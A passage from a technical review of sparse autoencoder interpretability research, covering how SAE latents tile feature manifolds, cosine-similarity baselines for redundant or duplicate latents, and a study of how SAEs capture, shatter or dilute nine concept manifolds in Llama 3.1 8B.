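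The explanations of ringing, the alignment in the boundary heads and the need for several heads all rely on the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object. A description of the comparison in terms of latents has to list every interaction between a count latent and a width latent, while the geometric description is a single rotation. They call the extra work a "complexity tax". But they could draw the curve only because they could label every token with its true count, which isn't possible for a feature that nobody knows how to measure.

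Inspecting latents one at a time can also miss such a family. Dozens of latents in Haiku seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on texts of controlled width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also found SAE latents with hill-shaped responses to position, and reported that automatically generated labels often missed their role in counting.

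### Do larger dictionaries tile the curve more finely?

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. They present the result as evidence against Michaud and colleagues' worry that larger dictionaries would keep dividing a manifold more finely.

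According to the earlier argument, ripples let latents respond to shorter arcs and might therefore attract more latents. The latents in Haiku do respond to separate stretches of a rippled curve, but the stretches didn't get shorter in larger dictionaries. Noise may be one reason. If individual activation vectors specify the count only to within about five characters, latents with much narrower ranges would add little.

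Three dictionaries trained on one model are a small sample. The number of latents can also grow through feature splitting by line width, which adds latents without changing the range of counts each one covers. For example, three latents were all active at counts of about 20 to 45, but one was active at every line width, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active near the end of the line.

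### Distance along a manifold

Ringing raises the question of what we can infer from the cosine between two activation vectors about the values they represent. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives conditions under which small distances determine the answer. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the years of a century with the number of years between them. A vector φ(z) of length 1 represents each value z, and a separate number, the strength of the feature, scales this vector.

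The theory makes two assumptions. The first is that φ is continuous and never gives two values the same vector. With a technical condition on the set of values, this means that the representation has the same basic shape as the feature: a cycle becomes a closed loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends. The second is that, for values close enough together, the cosine depends only on their distance d:

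cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

Here g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The theorem then states that any path through the feature's values and the corresponding path through activation space have proportional lengths:

length in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature

Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For a small step, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the step has length √(−2g′(0)) · d. A long path is a series of small steps, each scaled by the same factor.

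On the five-dimensional loop, the cosine for a small angle θ (in radians) is about 1 − θ², so the factor is √2, compared with 1 on a plain circle. The ripples therefore make the loop 41% longer than the circle, although both curves stay at distance 1 from the origin. The theorem gives the correct distance between opposite points on the loop if one adds up small steps along the curve. The cosine between the two endpoints can't be used directly, because it is higher for opposite points than for points 90 degrees apart.

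### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colour names and dates of the year, using vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the 20th century, using vectors from GPT-2. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. They guessed that the feature's own distance was the angle between hues for colours, the number of days around the calendar for dates, and the number of years apart for years.

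For dates, distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. For colours the agreement was weaker. The years came in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than the theory predicts if every year counts equally. The researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, and the correlation reached 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The scale is reasonable, but the researchers chose it after their first guess failed, so the 0.99 is weaker support for the theory than a successful prediction made in advance would be.

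The method also required reducing the embedding vectors to a few principal components, even though the discarded components often had clear structure. A single false link between distant parts of a curve can cause large errors, and the method often required removing such links by hand. The comparison with output probabilities in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* does not require a guess about the distance between the feature's values. It also covers a video model, where the feature is position in a simulated environment.

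### From activations to decoder directions

The theorem concerns the vectors a network produces, so applying it to an SAE requires the decoder directions to lie on or near the manifold. Modell and colleagues conjecture that the sparsity penalty encourages this and that it causes much of the observed feature splitting. They don't test the conjecture. Even their data on years came from SAE reconstructions, not from a comparison of decoder directions with the original activations.

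The decoder directions must also be close enough together for the small-step formula to work. The formula would underestimate the length of the five-dimensional loop by about 5% with ten evenly spaced latents, and by 30% with four. Haiku's decoder directions seem to meet the first condition, since they lie close to the curve and show the same ringing. The SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on shells of varying radius probably don't meet the second, because their few decoder directions are at least 90 degrees apart.

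## Nearest-neighbour cosine similarities across whole dictionaries

Engels and colleagues found their circles by inspecting clusters one at a time, and Gurnee and colleagues knew in advance that they wanted a character count. Neither approach shows what share of an SAE's latents tile manifolds. Checking the whole dictionary (all the decoder directions of one SAE) might show this, and it needs no labels. Michaud and colleagues looked at each latent's nearest-neighbour cosine similarity, the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any other in the same SAE. Tiling brings decoder directions close together, as on the toy circle, so if a few manifolds took up most of the latents, many of these values should be close to 1.

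### How close random directions come

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size. In an SAE with N latents, each latent has nearly N chances of a close neighbour, and the best of N random cosines is roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has d = 2,304, so by this calculation a random pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.02. A random direction's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.09 among 16,384 latents and 0.10 among 262,144, so dictionary width alone makes almost no difference. A typical nearest neighbour would reach 0.5 only with more than 10¹⁴⁰ random directions.

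Trained decoder directions don't fill the space evenly, which raises the baseline a little. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) measured the variance of the decoder directions along each principal component for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Over the 100 largest components, the variance falls roughly as the component's rank to the power −0.47. If that trend continued through all 2,304 components, the directions would be about as crowded as random ones in 1,200 dimensions, and a direction's nearest neighbour in a dictionary of 16,384 would have a cosine of about 0.13 with it.

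The right baseline also depends on which cosine one reports. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that respond to slang, using words such as "fire" that have both a literal and a slang sense. The study ranked the 131,072 latents of an SAE separately for English, Hebrew and Russian, and nine latents at layer 9 were in the top 100 for all three languages. The average cosine within this group was 0.065, an angle of 86 degrees, which is more than four times the average absolute cosine between these latents and randomly chosen ones (0.0150). At layer 20, a group of ten latents averaged 0.152, against 0.0195 for the random comparison.

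For random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions, the mean cosine over the 36 pairs that nine latents form would rarely be more than 0.006 from zero, so a mean of 0.065 is good evidence that the nine directions share something. A nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.065 would not be evidence of this, because by the formula above, a random direction in an SAE of this width would have a nearest neighbour at about 0.08.

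A histogram of all pairs has the opposite weakness. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compares the cosines of all pairs of decoder directions with those of random vectors and finds only slightly more high values. Such a histogram could easily obscure close neighbours. If the decoder directions in a dictionary of 16,384 latents formed 8,192 identical pairs, only one in every 16,383 of all possible pairs would have a high cosine.

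### The Gemma Scope SAEs

Michaud and colleagues plotted the nearest-neighbour cosines for several Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The values were well above what random directions would give, but few were close to 1. Some of the SAEs had a small bump at the high end of the distribution, where between 10 and 100 latents had a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. In an SAE with 262,144 latents, 100 latents are 0.04%.

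They examined this bump in one SAE with 262,144 latents and an average of 121 active per token. For every latent they investigated in the bump, the nearest neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs can't be tiling a manifold together.

The live latents paired with the dead ones were also unusual, in that many of them were active on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation, but they wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and then lost one of two neighbouring latents because the penalty on active latents outweighed the benefit of keeping both. If so, the dead latent's decoder direction would remain where it was when the latent stopped learning, since an inactive latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

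The same would be true if the two latents had started out as accidental duplicates, so the dead latent alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Checkpoints saved during training could show which digits it once responded to. It was probably a tile if those digits were neighbours of its partner's, and probably a copy if they were the same.

How much does the shortage of very high cosines tell us about tiling? For a circle, a lot. Neighbours have a cosine above 0.97 once 26 or more latents are evenly spaced around it, so an SAE that put hundreds of latents on a plain circle would show up clearly. In higher dimensions there is far more room. Suppose one keeps adding directions to a sphere as long as no pair has a cosine above 0.97. When no more fit, every point on the sphere must be within 14 degrees of some direction, and this gives a minimum for how many there are:

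| Dimensions the sphere spans | Directions that fit with no pair above 0.97 |
|---|---|
| 2 (a circle) | 25 |
| 3 | at least 67 |
| 4 | at least 320 |
| 8 | at least 130,000 |

An SAE could use tens of thousands of latents on one eight-dimensional manifold without any two having a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the toy experiments, the loss on a thin sphere in eight dimensions was still falling at 10,000 latents, and 10,000 latents spread over that sphere would have nearest-neighbour cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. Ripples lower the similarities further, even for curves, which have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

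The Gemma Scope result is fairly good evidence against very dense tiling of simple low-dimensional shapes. It is much weaker evidence about the broad middle of the distribution, where coarse tiling would look the same as clusters of related topics.

The measure also misses a manifold that an SAE represents with one positive and one negative latent per axis, as does Engels and colleagues' clustering. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of latents active on a large share of tokens, instead takes each latent's cosine of largest magnitude, positive or negative. This picks out pairs in which both the encoder and the decoder directions are nearly opposite. The method would detect a manifold represented with such pairs, although it wouldn't show which pairs belonged to the same manifold.

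### Duplicates in an image model

Michaud and colleagues got a different result with InceptionV1, an image classifier. They trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on one of its middle layers, and a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents had a neighbour with a very high cosine similarity. The layer has 480 dimensions, so the random baseline is about 0.19, which is roughly twice that of the Gemma SAEs but still far too low to explain these similarities.

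An image model has obvious candidates for manifolds, such as the angle of an edge, but Michaud and colleagues point out that the SAE may instead have learned some latents twice. An L1 penalty does little to prevent this, because replacing one latent with activation 1 by two latents with the same direction and activations of 0.5 leaves the reconstruction and the total activation unchanged. A penalty on the number of active latents would rise from 1 to 2, so training discouraged such duplicates in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU.

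Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that sparsity penalties already discourage latents that are active on the same inputs, because merging two of them into one would lower the penalty. This is true of a penalty on the number of active latents. It is true of an L1 penalty only if the two decoder directions differ, as in absorption, because merging two identical latents leaves the total activation unchanged.

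Comparing the two models can't settle whether InceptionV1 has more tiling, because the SAEs differ in activation function, penalty and width as well as in what they reconstruct. Training a JumpReLU SAE on the same InceptionV1 layer would help, because if the close neighbours disappeared, duplication would be their likely cause.

### Five reasons for a high cosine

| Why two decoder directions are close | How to check |
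|---|---|
| The latents tile a manifold | Sort the inputs by meaning. The two latents should respond to adjacent ranges, and other latents should continue the sequence. |
| The latents are duplicates | Compare their activations. Replacing both with one latent should barely change the reconstruction. |
| One latent is a dead twin | Count activations over a very large sample and look for the nearest living neighbour. |
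| The latents share a parent concept, for example through absorption | Subtract the part that the whole group has in common. What remains should have no order. |
| All decoder directions share a mean | Average the cosines between randomly chosen latents. If the average is well above zero, subtract the mean direction and start again. |

The shared mean is the easiest explanation to rule out. For unit vectors, the average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. In the SAEs that Kialy and colleagues used, random latents had an average cosine of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20, so a common direction accounted for only about 0.1% of their squared length, too little to explain a cosine of even 0.065.

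The other checks need data on when latents are active, and the test for a sequence needs more than two latents at a time. Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally for tools that treat groups of latents as units, and tried alternatives to cosine similarity for finding the groups.

### Do latents that are active together lie together?

Li and colleagues tested the link between latents' decoder directions and their activity on a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 latents, an average of 41 of which were active per token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two latents as occurring together if both were active in the same block. They then divided the latents into groups called "lobes" using only these counts, not the decoder directions.

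With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

The results depended on the measure of co-occurrence. The best of the five tested was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two latents each occur in 1% of blocks, phi is −0.01 when they never share a block and 0.49 when half of their blocks coincide. The simple matching coefficient, which also counts blocks where both latents are absent as agreement, would be 0.98 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

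To compare the lobes with the geometry, Li and colleagues also clustered the same latents by decoder cosine similarity. The two sets of clusters agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's lobe from its decoder direction did 74 standard deviations better than the same classifier on random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from zero.

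A plot of phi for each latent and its nearest neighbours by cosine shows that close neighbours tended to occur in the same blocks more often than random pairs. The effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

So some of the excess of high cosines in Gemma's SAEs probably comes from shared topics. Co-occurrence within a block of 256 tokens is too coarse to separate latents with related meanings from latents that only share a topic. The latents for Monday and Thursday could both be active in one calendar entry even though they never respond to the same token, and two latents for unrelated algebra terms could both be active in one passage of algebra. If co-occurrence mostly tracks subject matter, that may be why Engels and colleagues found no interesting clusters with it.

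Li and colleagues also estimated how clustered the whole dictionary is from the distance between each direction and its k-th nearest neighbour. The decoder directions were more clustered than a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. This baseline is stricter than random directions because it already allows for the uneven spread of the decoder directions. It is unclear which layers were the most clustered, because the text names the middle layers but a figure caption gives them a lower value of the clustering measure.

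### Counting redundant latents

Other researchers measure close neighbours to find out how many latents an SAE wastes. The simplest measure is "coherence", the highest cosine between any two decoder directions. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports it for SAEs on image-and-text models. A single dead latent whose direction nearly matches another's is enough to push coherence close to 1, so it is a poor guide to how similar the other directions in the dictionary are.

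Zhang and Wang count every pair of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as redundant. They applied this threshold to more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, on models including GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At least one latent was dead in 52% of the redundant pairs for JumpReLU SAEs, 39% for standard ReLU, 22% for TopK and 0.1% for Gated SAEs. They counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on about 12,000 tokens, a far looser standard than the 250 million tokens Michaud and colleagues used. A latent that is active once in 100,000 tokens would usually count as dead under this looser standard.

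After removing those pairs, Zhang and Wang examined which latents appeared in the remaining pairs. They ranked latents by "dominance", a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In about 72% of the SAEs, the top quarter had more redundant partners than average.

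This is roughly what one would expect if frequent, strongly active features attracted extra latents, which is the central worry about manifolds. But duplicates of common latents would also produce it. The pattern varies with SAE design. In GPT-2 Small, JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents had about a million redundant pairs, and only 0.5% were in the top quarter.

Pair counts can mislead readers about how many latents are involved, because the number of pairs in a group of similar latents grows roughly with the square of the group's size. For standard ReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents on TinyStories, a tiny one-layer model, Zhang and Wang counted 1.3 million redundant pairs within the top quarter. A single group of about 1,600 latents that all point in similar directions would produce that many.

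A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose threshold for redundancy, because 51% of one direction's squared length is still orthogonal to the other direction. Neighbouring latents on the toy circle with eight latents would count as redundant, although the extra latents lower the L1 penalty.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) argues against relying on one threshold and proposes a stricter count of duplicates. It drops dead latents, then groups the rest so that every pair in a group has a cosine similarity above the threshold, and repeats this at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

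Requiring every pair in a group to exceed the similarity threshold would split up a tiled manifold, as it would the weekday ring. With 24 latents evenly spaced on a circle, linking neighbours at 0.9 puts all 24 in one group. Requiring every pair to exceed 0.9 limits groups to two latents, and even a threshold of 0.6 limits them to four. Finding few large groups with this method is good evidence against mass duplication, but the count would be much the same whether or not the SAE had tiled its manifolds.

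### Same direction, different inputs

Decoder cosine ignores when latents are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set it beside a second measure, the similarity of two latents' activations over a sample of inputs:

ρ = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] · E[zₖ²])

E stands for the average over inputs. The value is 0 if the two latents are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

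They prove that decoder cosine and ρ do not constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs every input exactly. For example, an SAE could use one latent for a direction in English text and another for the same direction in French text, which gives a cosine of 1 and a ρ of 0. Or it could use two perpendicular latents that always switch on together in fixed proportion, which gives a cosine of 0 and a ρ of 1. Leask and colleagues found that the two measures matched closely for pairs with a cosine above 0.5, but they compared latents from two different SAEs, where one expects near-copies. Within one SAE, sparsity discourages similar latents from being active together.

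Decoder cosine and ρ together can separate tiles from duplicates. On the ideal toy circle with 24 latents, neighbouring latents have a decoder cosine of 0.97 but a calculated ρ of only 0.25, and latents two steps apart have a ρ of 0. Finer tiling would push the cosine between neighbours towards 1 but leave their ρ at about 0.25. Two duplicates that split the activation between them on every input would have a ρ of 1. Real encoders switch on more gradually than ideal ones, so real tiles would overlap more, but the difference in ρ should still be visible. Nobody seems to have plotted ρ against decoder cosine for the close neighbours in Gemma Scope or InceptionV1.

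Copies that split the inputs between them are harder to tell from tiles. Zhang and Wang call this "sharding" and give an example from an SAE with 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M, a small research model. One latent is active on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In the sample, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, and they were active together 7 times.

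Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the logit of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61, and the two sets of changes had a cosine of 0.94. They conclude that the latents write nearly the same thing in different contexts.

Suvorikova and colleagues would give this pair a much lower similarity. They measure causal similarity by removing each latent's contribution where it is active and comparing the changes in the output. If the rest of the model were linear, that similarity could never exceed ρ, which is about 0.05 for 7 shared occasions with equally strong activations. The two results are compatible because the directions have similar effects when added at the same place, but the two latents are hardly ever active at the same place.

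The example also isn't clearly different from tiling. A cosine of 0.74 is an angle of 42 degrees, which is large enough that it could reflect a difference in meaning between "the" and "whose". Strict sharding requires nearly identical directions. In a wider sample of pairs with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 22% were active at largely separate positions. In another 15%, one latent's positions lay largely inside the other's, as can happen with absorption. Most pairs were in neither group.

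Latents with close decoder directions usually have some relation in meaning. Zhang and Wang had a language model write a short description of each latent, then compared the descriptions for 95,206 pairs. Similarity of description rose with decoder cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.42, and the correlation was positive in 130 of 136 SAEs. However, the scatter is wide, and related descriptions are as consistent with a topic cluster as with a manifold.

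To allow for splitting, Suvorikova and colleagues match whole dictionaries instead of single latents. They weight each latent by its average squared activation and use optimal transport to match the weight of one SAE's latents to the other's. Suppose a latent in one SAE corresponds to four in another, all with the same decoder direction and each active on a quarter of the original's weight. Its ρ with each of the four is only 0.5, which looks like a poor match, but the method assigns a quarter of its weight to each and so recovers the split. Their proof treats this group in isolation. In a full dictionary, the same weight could also be matched to other latents, and the latents that tile a curve don't share one direction.

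### Retraining with a different random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random initialisations offer another check on tiling. They would probably place their latents at different positions along a manifold, but with fine tiling each latent would still have a close match in the other SAE. If each SAE has N evenly spaced latents on a circle, every latent in one is within 180°/N of a latent in the other, so its best cosine similarity is at least 0.92 for N = 8 and 0.99 for N = 24. If larger SAEs used their extra latents mainly to tile more finely, the best matches between such pairs should get closer as width increases.

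*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports the opposite for SAEs on Pythia-160M, where the average cosine between matched latents falls as the number of latents rises. The trend is very similar for nearest-neighbour matching, which lets several latents share one partner, and one-to-one matching, which doesn't. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this similarity to most latents getting their nearest neighbour under either method.

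For that model at least, this is weak evidence against the idea that most of the added latents go into ever finer tiling, because an average over the whole dictionary can hide a minority of tiles. Longer training also raised the similarity between seeds, so some of the mismatch may come from rare latents that weren't fully trained.

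## Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Statistics for a whole dictionary don't reveal which close pairs of latents belong to a manifold. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues published a study that instead starts from the manifolds of nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and examines how SAEs of several designs reconstruct them. The SAEs preserved the shapes of the concepts but spread each concept over many overlapping latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder cosine similarity is a poor way to find these latents, but their test of it was small and probably biased against it.

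### The concepts and the steering check

For each concept, the data are activation vectors from layer 19 of the model's 32 layers, recorded at the last token of texts that varied mainly in that concept. Each vector has d = 4,096 dimensions.

| Concept | Shape | Texts | Source of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Paraboloid | about 900 | "The hex code … is for the color" |
| Temperature | Line | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" |
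| Age | Line | 99 | "They are … years old." |
| Geography | Tree | about 4,000 | Coordinates, followed by "are in the country of" |
| Day of the week | Circle | 420 | "It's [time] on [day]" |
| Year | Helix | 199 | "The date is [year]" |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 | An existing dataset on formality in online writing |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
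| Political bias | One continuous dimension | varies | A synthetic dataset, expanded with GPT-5 |

A concept listed as a line in the table has two ends, but it can still curve in activation space. When the researchers plotted the vectors along their leading principal components, nearby points had similar meanings, and the shapes were often curved.

Some of these texts isolate their concept better than others. Every temperature prompt ends with "outside", so the differences between the vectors must come from earlier in the sentence. The prompts for days and years end with the day or year itself, so those vectors also reflect which token comes last. The sentences for formality and length presumably also differ in topic.

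Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the model uses these shapes by steering along five of them: temperature, age, years, colours and days. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the vectors in each bin, and marked 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each average and the next. They then took one prompt from near the middle of the range, subtracted the concept's overall mean from a chosen point, and added the result to the prompt's activation vector. For temperature, they followed the prompt with ", which is" and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

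This is good evidence that the model reads the concept from the subspace, but weaker evidence that the curve matters, since a straight path from cold to hot might also pass through "warm". As described, the procedure also follows a shifted copy of the curve, because the starting vector already has its own offset from the mean. For the concept of years, the target tokens were 17 through 21, so the check covers the century but not the year within it.

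### The SAEs

The main experiments used five SAE designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The last two are variants of TopK. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. In Matryoshka SAEs, the latents are arranged in nested groups, and the smaller groups are trained to reconstruct the input without the rest.

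Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 and 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. They set the number of active latents to 64, 128 or 256, except in the L1 SAEs. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, which were 16 of the 25 they list. Among those kept, the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all have 32,768 latents and the L1 SAEs all have 65,536. Because width varies with design, the study provides little evidence about whether wider SAEs divide a manifold more finely.

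### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold.

In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold, and their activations act as coordinates. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold to within ε if there is a set S of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, such that for every point x on the manifold

‖x − Σ zⱼ(x)vⱼ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents j in S

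An SAE captures a concept only if the same set of latents works for all of the concept's values. For example, an SAE that needs one pair of latents for Monday and another for Thursday hasn't captured the days of the week.

In shattering, each latent is active on its own region of the manifold, and different points share almost no active latents. Moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on. The number of latents depends on the manifold's size, not on how many dimensions it spans.

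In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually from point to point. Each region has more latents than it needs, and no group as small as the embedding dimension can reconstruct the whole manifold. The full group often exceeds the embedding dimension by an order of magnitude.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, and the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish either from capture.

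### When capture is guaranteed

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which capture must occur. Let a manifold have embedding dimension k, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the SAE. Suppose that some k decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace, that the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

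Then those k latents capture the manifold to within a constant times λ.

The proof compares an exact description of a point, which uses only the k spanning latents, with the SAE's own description, which may use any latents and has an error of at most λ. The decoder directions, weighted by the differences between the two sets of coefficients, therefore sum to a vector of length at most λ. If the decoder directions are far enough from parallel, large coefficients outside the spanning group would produce a longer vector, so those coefficients must be small and removing them adds little error. The constant grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

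| Embedding dimension (k) | μ must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.07 |

These limits are very strict because they apply to every pair in the dictionary. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.10, which is too high for a six-dimensional manifold. Trained SAEs for GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 all contain pairs with cosines well above 0.33, so the theorem doesn't apply to them for any manifold that needs two or more dimensions. They might still capture such a manifold, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

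The condition also excludes tiling, because at most two directions in a plane can have absolute cosines below 1/3 with each other. An ordinary SAE needs at least three directions to reconstruct a circle around the origin, and at least two of those must have an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more with each other.

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an idealised encoder. This encoder uses the trained decoder directions but computes the coefficients, which may be negative, by orthogonal matching pursuit. This method repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the remaining error and refits all the coefficients chosen so far. A real encoder computes its coefficients in one pass and can't revise them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a decoder direction can be correct while its latent almost never activates, because TopK keeps selecting other latents.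 Finding the right directions in the decoder therefore doesn't prove that the SAE uses them.

### Restricted R² on 48 known shapes

Nobody knows the true manifolds in a language model, so Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic ones. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (a sheet rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the 2 million training inputs was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once.

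They measured capture with a score called restricted R²:

1. Run the SAE on new inputs and record the activations.
2. Select the inputs that contain a given manifold, and look up what the manifold contributed to each.
3. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in those contributions. Subtract what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
4. Set the activations of all other latents to zero.
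5. Reconstruct the contributions from the n latents that remain.
6. Divide the squared error by the variance of the true contributions, and subtract the result from 1.

A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates that the sparse autoencoder has captured the manifold. The activations come from inputs with four manifolds, so the score also drops if the encoder confuses one manifold with another.

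The score can understate how well an SAE captures a manifold. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, as in the toy experiments. Step 3 picks one latent from each axis. Those two directions span the plane, so the two opposite latents would explain nothing more in it, and the procedure has no basis for picking them. The chosen pair reconstructs only the positive half of each coordinate, so the score is 0.5. No other pair could score above 0.75 on this circle, because non-negative sums of two directions cover less than half the plane. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recognise the underlying limitation in *Structuring Sparsity*, a follow-up from much of the same group, and allow negative activations in their own autoencoders.

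Bhalla and colleagues also counted the latents active on at least 10% of a manifold's points and measured how widely the points that activated each latent were spread. As they allowed more latents to be active, the SAE passed through three stages. When few could be active, unrelated manifolds shared latents. At an intermediate number, a compact group of latents spanned each manifold. When many could be active, several redundant latents were active at each point. They call the first stage shattering, but latents shared by unrelated manifolds differ from latents that each cover one region of a single manifold.

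It is unclear how many latents are active at the intermediate stage. Restricted R² peaked at about 4 active latents, while in a separate analysis of joint activity the groups were cleanest at about 8 to 16. The second range makes more sense because the eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so an input with four of them has about 10.5 coordinates to reconstruct. An SAE limited to 4 active latents would have only one for each manifold in that input, and one latent can't track two coordinates that vary separately.

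The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect. The embedding dimensions of its 48 manifolds add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so by the paper's criterion the features aren't in superposition. Random subspaces still overlap somewhat, but a real network may have to fit far more features into its space.

### Many latents per concept in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then applied restricted R² to the nine concepts in Llama. On average across concepts and SAE designs, the variance explained rose as they added latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds instead of capturing them.

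Some of the extra latents may have other causes. In Llama, a concept's own contribution to an activation vector is unknown, so the whole vector presumably has to stand in for it. Vectors from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences contain far more than sentence length, and an SAE needs latents for all of it. The score's failure to account for opposite latents could also delay the levelling off, though this matters less for a concept whose points all lie on one side of the origin.

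The activations of individual latents also support dilution, without relying on this score. When the researchers added latents to the reconstruction one at a time, each accounted for a local stretch of the manifold, and the result approached the manifold in straight pieces. Latents typically had smooth response curves that peaked over part of a concept's range and overlapped with those of other latents. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company where the study began, describes two temperature latents, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and one for extreme heat, that are active at opposite ends of the scale.

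The years look different because, in most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the final digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An SAE could then single out each of 199 years with about 30 latents, roughly 20 for decades and 10 for digits, instead of 199. A latent that is active in 1947, 1957 and 1967 doesn't cover one stretch of the timeline, so this arrangement is closer to the composition of colours and shapes than to the tiling of a scale.

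The final-digit latents may result from Llama's tokenizer, which splits numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left. "1947" becomes "194" and "7", and the activation vector comes from the token "7", so a latent for the final digit could just be detecting that token. This would also explain the contrast with GPT-2, where most year latents covered a range of years. Prompts that continue for a few words after the year would show whether the digit latents remain.

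To map where each latent was most active for days of the week, the researchers sampled points throughout the space of the top three principal components, including points between and beyond the real activation vectors, and coloured each point by its strongest latent. Different latents were strongest for different days. In TopK SAEs, the boundaries between regions divided the space by angle, while in L1 SAEs they were closer to flat planes. The earlier argument about circles of varying radius predicts this difference.

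### Different SAEs, similar coordinates

SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, which differed only in their random seed, shared just 30% of them. Manifolds may explain this, since two SAEs can tile the same curve from different starting points.

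Bhalla and colleagues used optimal transport to match the latents of their SAEs. The decoder directions matched only weakly. Activations on random text matched slightly better, but with no clear alignment. Activations on inputs from one manifold matched strongly.

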